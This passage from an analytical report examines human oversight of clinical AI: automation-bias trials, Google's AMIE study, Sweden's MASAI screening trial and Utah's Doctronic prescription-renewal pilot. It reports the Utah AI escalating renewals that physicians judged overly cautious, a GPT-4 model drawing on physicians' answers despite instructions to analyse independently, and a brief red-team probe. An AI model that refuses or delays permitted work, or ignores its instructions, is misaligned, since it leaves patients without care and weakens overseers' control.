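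The three extra models serve as a cheap second reviewer and, like a human one, they could miss the same errors as the first reviewer. The researchers inserted the errors in this trial on purpose, so the extra models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, for example because a rare disease looks very much like a common one, other models trained on similar text may well make the same mistake and give it a green light. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a much harder test of this safeguard.

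A hospital could hide doubtful AI advice instead of flagging it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who judged three cases without AI and then six with it. Some of the AI-assisted cases showed every prediction, and others left out those most likely to be wrong. Hiding these predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. Perhaps they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. An endocrinologist used to seeing a thyroid tool flag suspicious nodules could easily read a blank field as "benign".

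### Earlier experiments with misleading AI

A 2023 randomised study of written cases by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, found the same weakness with other kinds of software. Recommendations from a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in later work, explanations sometimes even increased trust in wrong recommendations. US device law exempts some software on the condition that a professional can review the basis of its advice, but Jabbour's result suggests that clinicians can see a stated basis for bad advice and still follow it.

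In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a BI-RADS category supposedly suggested by a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

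| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Hospitals that choose senior doctors as reviewers can therefore expect them to accept fewer errors, but still many.

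According to the review, these percentages should not be applied to real practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions instead of using an AI system. The outcome also includes errors other than missed cancers, such as putting a harmless finding in the wrong BI-RADS category.

People may defer to advice in general as much as to computers. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice significantly lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. This is a serious problem for co-signing because the first clinician's conclusion is also advice. Hiding the AI output from the co-signer would leave much of the influence in place if they still saw their colleague's conclusion.

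### How often real mistakes get through

Researchers who plant errors in AI advice have to plant many, because a trial with 44 physicians would otherwise yield very little data. The advice was wrong in half of one group's cases in Qazi's first trial, and in 30% of the main set in Dratsch's experiment. A hospital would probably not keep a tool that was wrong that often.

A randomised trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI model that reads slides of lung tissue, used the model's own mistakes instead. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 readings, or 0.6%. Twelve of these, or 0.2% of all readings, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Overall, AI assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about two and a half.

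Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), recorded participants' assessments before they saw the AI's answer. It reports that wrong AI advice overturned correct first assessments at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it seemed to worsen the effect on performance. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

These rates are far lower than Dratsch's, but they have a different denominator. Dratsch's percentages cover only mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion, whereas the lung figures are shares of all AI-assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right. A figure as low as 0.2% could therefore mean that the pathologists caught most of the model's mistakes or that the model made few.

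Planted errors may bias a trial in either direction. A physician who finds two mistakes in six cases may become suspicious of the rest, which would make reviewers look better than they are in practice. But researchers choose errors that are plausible and serious, whereas many of a tool's natural errors may be obvious or trivial. These trials are therefore better for comparing safeguards, such as advice with and without a traffic light, than for predicting what share of errors a hospital's reviewers will catch.

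GPT-4o, the model in Qazi's first trial, is also out of date. Current models make fewer mistakes, so a reviewer today would see fewer errors. The reviewer might not catch a larger share of them, though, because the remaining errors could be harder to spot.

Human review can work very well on suitable tasks. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard drug name often looks odd on the page, and the clinician remembers what they said. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Even this kind of review takes time, with editing averaging 4.5 minutes per note in one simulation.

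### Answering before seeing the AI

If the AI's answer biases the reviewer, an obvious remedy is to make the reviewer answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start of each case. The other group first wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps using conventional references. They then saw the AI's analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs, and kept or revised their answers.

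Physicians who saw the AI's advice before answering scored 85%, while those who answered first and then saw the advice scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The physicians who answered first had scored 75% before seeing the advice. The group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could also be due to chance.

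This result is limited evidence against hiding the AI's answer, because the trial had no planted errors and the AI scored 87% by itself. When advice is that good, physicians gain by following it, so any procedure that makes them hold on to their first answer will reduce accuracy somewhat. Answering first should help when the AI is wrong, but Everett and colleagues didn't measure that separately.

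The AI's opinion may also have been influenced by the physicians' answers. Physicians in the answer-first group pasted their own answers into the chat together with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it used them in its own analysis anyway. A hospital that wants an independent AI opinion should therefore keep the clinician's answer out of the prompt.

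*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a study in which people interpreted X-rays before seeing AI feedback and could then change their answers. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 points among students. Incorrect feedback can therefore lead people to abandon a correct answer they have already given, but the loss was much smaller than in the mammography experiment. Everyone in this comparison answered before seeing the feedback, so it doesn't show that answering first was the reason for the smaller loss.

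On those figures, feedback would improve average accuracy even if it were right in only about 30% of cases. A hospital that measures only the average effect of an AI tool could easily conclude that its reviewers are reviewing the advice well when they are accepting a good share of the tool's mistakes.

### Physician review of AMIE's drafts

In the experiments so far, the physician made the diagnosis and the AI advised. Google's researchers have tested an arrangement closer to sign-off, in which the AI interviews the patient and drafts the decision. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, used a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) built on the Gemini 2.0 Flash model. It works in four steps:

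1. AMIE interviews the patient by text. It may not give individual medical advice, and a separate AI agent checks each message and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a recommendation.
2. AMIE writes a clinical note with the patient's account, any measurements, a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
3. A primary care physician reads the note next to the full transcript and edits whatever seems wrong or missing.
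4. The physician either approves the message for sending or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient.

The physician can do the last two steps at any time after the interview, so nobody has to supervise the conversation live. The patient receives no advice until the physician approves it, so this arrangement would be A2 on Liu and Liu's scale.

The study used 60 invented scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice as AMIE and write the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with a median of 12 years in practice then reviewed the notes without knowing whether a human or AMIE had written them. A separate panel of physicians rated the notes before and after the reviewers edited them.

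| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Edits improved the quality of the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Panel rated the overall result after review favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

(The figures for correct diagnoses come from an automated rater that also runs on Gemini.)

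AMIE's drafts were better than the humans' drafts, and review did little to improve them. The edits made AMIE's diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worse in 13, and no better or worse in the other 43. AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in about 11 scenarios, so the reviewers did have errors to correct. Edits to the plans made AMIE's recommendations on tests worse and those on follow-up better. The panel judged that the reviewers had edited the patient message inappropriately in 43.3% of cases, though the reviewers often believed that their edits were clinically significant.

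Vedadi and colleagues suggest several explanations. Some of the effect could be regression towards the mean, because a very good draft has more room to get worse than better, and a poor one has more room to improve. The reviewers had no training in the task and may have disagreed with the panel about what a note is for, since some shortened the text or removed the reasoning behind a diagnosis. The reviewers also had only two options at the end, and in interviews several physicians wanted others, such as phoning the patient or sending them for urgent care.

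Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers did one part of the job well, consistently correcting details in AMIE's notes that didn't match the interview. AMIE's notes sometimes contained such errors, about as often as the humans' notes did. In one case, the note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so listed an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The reviewers had the transcript next to the note and could compare the two. The nurses in the chemotherapy simulation also did best at this kind of checking.

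Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing AMIE's work than they would on a full consultation by text. This figure is approximate because the consultation times come from an earlier AMIE study. Physicians took slightly longer to review AMIE's notes than human-written ones, probably because AMIE's notes are longer, and they described the editing as mentally demanding.

The human interviewers were at a disadvantage because physicians aren't used to taking a history by text or without telling the patient what they think. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general comparison between AMIE and clinicians. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. This makes the finding that review barely helped more believable, because a company that wants to sell supervised AI has little to gain from it.

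Other studies suggest that reviewers reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

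Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI handle the cases in which it is confident and giving the rest to clinicians, who would get AI help only when they are unsure. This would reduce the amount of review, but if the AI is confident but wrong, its error would reach the patient without anyone checking it.

### Adding a second human reviewer

No published experiment appears to have tested co-signing itself, or compared co-signers who can see the AI output with those who can't. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, none of the routine readers saw the AI's opinion, so the study couldn't compare routine readers who saw it with those who didn't.

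The closest experiment is *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists in France acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes that a first reader had drawn around suspicious areas, and could accept or dismiss each box or add their own. The first reader was either a commercial AI tool or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. In a random half of the cases, the second reader learned which it was. Each second reader read both breasts of every woman, for 1,760 readings in total.

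Second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%) but dismissed 13 of the 316 that the first reader had correctly marked, for a net gain of 7 cancers. They also cleared 193 of 394 false alarms and added 55 new ones. These counts are rough, because they imply more first-reader false alarms than the averages elsewhere in the paper do. A co-signing programme that recorded only the errors its co-signers caught would leave out the 13 cancers that the second readers dismissed.

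The second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. When the AI's and a colleague's first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI's. Most of this difference came from dismissing the AI's false alarms, so it is weaker evidence of how well the second readers found cancers that the AI had missed. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised so many false alarms.

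The second readers' correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when they were told who had made the first reading. This seems to conflict with Gaube's finding that the label on bad advice made no difference. However, Sossavi's readers had received a one-page summary of the tool's performance and common failures beforehand, so the label "AI" gave them a reason to look for particular mistakes. The summary resembles a short model card, so the result may be an early sign that registry information could make reviewers more effective. But the study had no group without the summary, and the affiliations listed on the paper include Hera-MI, which makes the tool.

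When a clinician accepts an AI error, the co-signer sees it under a colleague's name. If co-signers trust colleagues more than software, as these radiologists did, they could scrutinize the error less than if it came straight from the AI. A hospital could reduce this risk by marking which parts of a decision came from the AI. Researchers could test this fairly simply by taking AI-assisted decisions with known errors and randomly assigning co-signers to see the whole record, the record with the AI's contribution marked, or only the patient's data.

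## Clinical trials and live pilots that change the number of reviewers

In real care, researchers have more often used AI to remove a reviewer than to add one. The best evidence comes from Sweden, where a large randomised trial in breast screening dropped most second readings. The most disputed case is in Utah, where a company hopes to renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one.

### One radiologist or two in Sweden

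In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, and a consensus meeting may settle doubtful cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which reports the German PRAIM study, describes a shortage of radiologists in screening programmes, where they read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Most second readings therefore confirm that a normal mammogram is normal. A programme could skip many second readings at little risk if it could identify the mammograms that need one.

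The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

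*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final analysis. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to each arrangement, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
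| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests (interim) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (interim) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening failed to find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The two interim rows cover the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the detection rates at that stage were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a gain just short of statistical significance.

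The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. With double reading, 1,000 mammograms take 2,000 readings. If workload means the number of readings, a 44% cut leaves 1,120, so only about 120 of every 1,000 women had a second reading.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because these reveal cancers that nobody noticed at screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the rate with AI was noninferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin the researchers fixed beforehand. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but that is a difference of only about 11 women (roughly 82 against 93) and could be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, which slightly overstates what the interval cancers alone can show. The university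 also reports that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were advanced or aggressive.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, is optimistic about these extra detections because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question, because if AI mostly found dangerous cancers early, women in the AI group should have fewer of them at the next screening.

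### Where the second reader went

MASAI is a large test, in mammography, of the selective checking that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends for drugs. Its success depends on whether the software can identify which mammograms need a second reader, and the evidence on this from the comparison of Transpara versions is mixed.

The version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. For interval cancers the figure was 45.0%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with an interval cancer would have had one reader. The software is therefore much better at picking out mammograms in which radiologists find cancer than those in which they miss it, and a second reader is there for the misses. (Some interval cancers grow after the screening, so no number of readers could have found them.)

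A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but did no better on interval cancers, at 44.5%. Installing the update therefore changes which women get a second reader, even if the clinic keeps the same rule.

MASAI also removed most second readings at the same time as it gave the remaining readers a score and marks on the image. Together, these changes did at least as well as ordinary double reading. The trial had no group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with AI, so it did not test whether a second reader would still add something. It also did not test what would happen if a clinic dropped second readings while using software worse than Transpara. The experiments with planted errors suggest that a lone reader would often follow a bad score. In MASAI, any harm from following the software was smaller than the benefit, which is reassuring about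 this tool in this programme.

The trial's main strength is that it counted any cancer a woman developed after a clear mammogram against the screening arrangement that had cleared her, regardless of the radiologist's or the software's confidence. Its results therefore didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the AI.

### Keeping both readers and adding AI

PRAIM kept the two radiologists that the German programme requires. Each could choose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram. The software labelled some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists found 18% more cancers with AI than without it, and the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer was 20% higher.

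PRAIM shows that the software can work in ordinary screening, when radiologists choose how to use it. But because they had that choice and women weren't randomly assigned to the AI group, part of the difference in results between the groups could come from which radiologists used the software, or on which mammograms. Researchers can adjust only for differences they recorded. MASAI avoids this problem by assigning women at random. The two studies also answer different questions, since PRAIM can't show whether a programme could safely drop a reader.

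In PRAIM's safety net, the software checks the clinician, which reverses the usual order of review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that went further and made AI an independent third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set threshold, the mammogram went to the consensus meeting even when both radiologists had judged it normal. The three readers together did better than conventional reading.

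This is close to the independent check that drug safety specialists want and nurses rarely manage. However, people see the AI's verdict at the consensus meeting, so automation bias could still affect decisions there. The arrangement also does not reduce the number of readings.

Outside screening, the best-known test of AI as the checker comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda and OpenAI tested AI Consult, which runs in the background while a clinician records a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician decides how to respond. Independent physicians who rated the records found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI helped write the study, and better records don't necessarily mean healthier patients. Still, the order of work makes sense, because the clinician reaches a view first and the software interrupts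 only to flag a possible mistake.

### How the Utah pilot renews a prescription

Utah, by contrast, is trying to reduce human review in steps. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with a licensing agency to temporarily suspend particular state rules for one company. The first such agreement for medical care was with Doctronic, which offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with physicians.

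The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", all the parties signed it in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a prescription database.
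3. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. The software applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The AI system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one.

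The original list had nearly 200 drugs. Many were very low-risk, such as vitamin D and antihistamines. But it also included apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug.

### Withdrawing the physician in three phases

The agreement reduces review as the number of patients grows:

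- **Phase one:** a physician reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but afterwards.
- **Phase three:** physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

On Liu and Liu's scale, the software moves from A2 in phase one, where a clinician authorises each action, to A3 in phase two, where it acts alone within limits. A physician still reviews every case in phase two, but the patient may already have taken the drug. In phase three, physicians normally review only 5–10% of renewals. A mistake that affects one renewal in 1,000 would appear in a 10% sample about once in every 10,000 renewals.

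The prescriptions carry a physician's name throughout. In the later phases, that physician may not have seen the case, and the state has promised not to discipline anyone merely for being the named prescriber. (Patients keep their right to sue.)

A sample of 250 renewals is small for a safety test. If physicians checked 250 and found none dangerous, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a dangerous-renewal rate above about 1.2%. If they checked another 1,000 and again found none, the limit would fall to about 0.24%. These samples are reasonable for testing whether the chatbot works at all, but serious harm from a routine renewal is presumably rarer than either limit.

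The state has since made phase one longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement because, under the original rule, 250 patients taking mostly statins and blood pressure pills could have been enough to move blood thinners out of phase one too.

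The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no passing thresholds. The office says that companies can propose benchmarks and that regulators must approve them.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report these figures:

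| | Share |
|---|---|
| Requests in which the AI recommended renewal | 72% |
| Of those, first reviewing physician agreed | 91% |
| Of those, first or second reviewing physician agreed | 97% |
| Requests that the AI escalated to a physician | 28% |
| Of those, physician found the escalation appropriate | 69% |
| Of those, physician found it overly cautious | 31% |

Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals. The first physician agreed with about 66 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other six or so. A second physician reviewed those six and thought about four could go ahead. Neither physician was satisfied with the remaining two or so. The AI escalated the other 28 requests, and physicians thought it had been too careful in about nine of them.

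As the state's office remarked, overcaution is the better kind of mistake for a new system. But a patient who gives up after an unnecessary delay may stop taking the drug. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more, but the office said it wasn't in a hurry. Tuning would also weaken the evidence collected so far, since the physicians reviewed the more cautious version. The agreement defines its phases by the number of patients rather than by software version.

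About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic used a published scale to grade the cases in which its physicians and its AI disagreed, and rated them all between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

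### Why agreement is weak evidence of safety

The physicians who reviewed the renewals work for Doctronic. The company's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* describes the reviewer as "one of our physicians". Doctronic needs good agreement figures to leave phase one, and its physicians presumably know that. Even an honest reviewer who isn't sure whether to ask for another blood test may give a colleague's product the benefit of the doubt.

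They also saw the AI's recommendation, which could have biased their check. In the experiments on AI advice, physicians often followed bad recommendations even though they had no stake in the product.

Another weakness, harder to fix with better reviewers, is that they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient on a blood pressure drug has had dizzy spells, but the chatbot asks about side effects in a way that doesn't lead the patient to mention them. The record then shows no side effects, and the AI and the physician both wrongly approve the renewal, which counts as perfect agreement. Having a physician interview a random sample of the same patients, without seeing the chat, would be a far better test.

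The 97% figure deserves even less weight than the 91%. According to the published description, a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had withheld approval, with no mention of a second review of the renewals the first had approved. The second review could therefore only increase agreement with the AI. Under a co-signing rule, both physicians would have to approve, so a second review could only lower the number of renewals that went through. For a safety estimate, the state would also want second opinions on a random selection of approved cases.

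High agreement is also easy to achieve when most cases are simple. If 95 of every 100 requests are harmless, a program that approves all 100 unread agrees with a careful physician 95% of the time but lets through all five harmful ones. Doctronic's system clearly doesn't approve everything, since it escalated 28% of requests. But the number of dangerous requests it caught matters more, and that can't be determined from these percentages.

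State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, makes a more favourable comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The AI can't be expected to reach 100% agreement, because physicians differ over whether a patient needs a laboratory test before a renewal, and it can't agree with both sides. But agreement only measures consistency. Two physicians who read the same incomplete record may agree with each other and with the AI about a renewal that none of them should have approved.

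In MASAI, interval cancers could reveal what screening had missed. The nearest equivalent in Utah would be to count bleeds, falls, hospital admissions and missed laboratory tests after renewal, and compare the rates with those of patients whose prescriptions were renewed in the ordinary way. Doctronic has to report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who ends up in hospital has no particular reason to tell the company. Without a comparison group, the state also couldn't tell whether the number of reports was high or low.

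The state has started to address some of this. Its slides list an independent evaluation, outside validation of the figures Doctronic reports, and an inquiry about the personnel involved.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The signatories argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because somebody has to check whether the dose still suits the patient, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. They warned that a patient who keeps renewing without these checks can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. They also accused the state of letting AI "or other financial motivations" override safety.

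The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued the next day, refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI asks about the same things the board wanted someone to check. The state denied having any financial interest, reminded the board that its role is advisory, and suggested that members had bypassed the open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

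The state and the board were mostly arguing about different phases. The state defended phase one, in which a physician approves everything, and its reply on that point is strong. The board objected to renewals without a physician's reassessment, which phases two and three are meant to allow. Evidence that phase one is safe wouldn't settle that objection, because in phase one a physician is there to catch the AI's mistakes.

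The board's complaint about consultation was also substantive. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic presents the pilot as a chance for the medical board to learn and promises to share the results with the board.

Doctronic's best argument, made in its proposal, is that clinicians often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. A chatbot that asks about interactions and new symptoms every time might well be safer than a clinic that approves a statin at a glance. The company also cites Bob Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who has said that he would let AI renew his own cholesterol drug. The argument may be right for statins. However, the board is judging the AI against a careful reassessment, while Doctronic judges it against a hurried one, and no published study compares the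 AI with ordinary renewals.

The pilot's use of medical records is also disputed. A physician at the patient's own clinic can open the chart, whereas Doctronic relies mostly on the patient's answers, the medicine bottle and the prescription database. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) examined whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing record. It weighed the advantages of access against the fact that other prescribers routinely have little information when they renew prescriptions. The state's slides later listed improved requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

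TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for errors. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued for a licensing system with common standards for AI that does a clinician's work. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) described doctors as wary of the programme.

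The board has set up a working group on AI that now meets the state's office regularly, and the office presents new proposals to it before approving them.

### Where press accounts differ from the agreement

Published descriptions of the pilot contradict each other, sometimes in ways that affect how safe it sounds. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. Under the signed agreement, physicians review every renewal for 1,000 patients in that phase, and sampling starts only in phase three. If the company planned to sample 10% in phase two, the state would lose about nine-tenths of the reviews that the agreement requires.

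JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes phase one as the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The signed text instead counts 250 patients in total, though the article's description is close to the amended rule. The article also says pain medicines are excluded, although the original drug list contained ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib.

In phase one, a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, although the agreement gives the software authority to approve renewals. TechTarget writes that the system renews prescriptions "autonomously", which is the goal but does not describe phase one.

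### Utah's newer pilots

By October 2026, Utah had authorised four more medical pilots. Legion Health's covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported the launch of the other three on 5 October. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes them as covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health runs the acne pilot, August AI the refill pilot, and Expect Fitness the pelvic floor pilot.

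Nolla's pilot crosses a line that the earlier ones respected, because the AI diagnoses the patient and chooses a new drug. The state has kept the task narrow. The AI may prescribe only certain creams and gels for mild to moderate acne in adults, and it must block or escalate anyone who is pregnant, breastfeeding or severely affected. The rules for review are also stricter than Doctronic's:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
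|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | A physician, first 250 patients (now 250 prescriptions per drug group) | A physician, first 250 requests | Two independent physicians, every prescription in the first stage |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |
| Review after issue | Every renewal, next 1,000 patients | Every request, next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
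| Long-term review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

(A hard stop is a fixed rule that blocks the AI from prescribing, for example to a pregnant patient.)

The Utah Department of Commerce published Legion's pass marks. Doctronic's results of 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's 98%. The companies may calculate agreement differently, and general practice is more varied than maintenance treatment for depression. It is still odd that Doctronic's programme, which covers a wider range of drugs, has no published threshold.

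A company whose future depends on a pass mark of 98% agreement has a reason to prefer reviewers who rarely object, which makes the outside evaluators more important than the exact pass mark. The state now says that independent auditors and academic organisations will examine decision logs and test the limits of the systems, and that outside evaluators will also vet new proposals. The slides for the medical board mention about 40 proposals waiting for evaluation. Under the care pathway rules that cover Nolla, a severe adverse event also returns the system to full physician review.

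Doctronic's original term ended in October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the state. According to Tanner's report, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November, so the pilot seems to have continued in phase one. The original plan would have let it leave that phase after 250 patients, and the slower pace suggests that the state is not in a hurry to remove the physician.

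Nolla's first stage is the closest any of these programmes comes to mandatory co-signing of AI decisions, although it is a condition of one company's pilot and not a general law. The state calls the two physicians "independent" but does not say whether they must be independent of Nolla, of each other's answers, or of the AI's recommendation. If each physician records a decision before seeing the other's, the pilot could measure how many of the AI's mistakes the first physician misses and how many of those the second catches, which no experiment has yet done. The state would have to collect and publish the two physicians' decisions separately, because a combined agreement rate would not show either number.

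## Alert fatigue: what happens when warnings and approvals multiply

Two physicians can look closely at every acne prescription in a small pilot. But a hospital that required a second signature on every AI-assisted decision would add thousands of requests to the warnings its clinicians already receive. Hospitals' long experience with those warnings suggests that clinicians would click through many of the requests after only a glance.

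### Why attention falls

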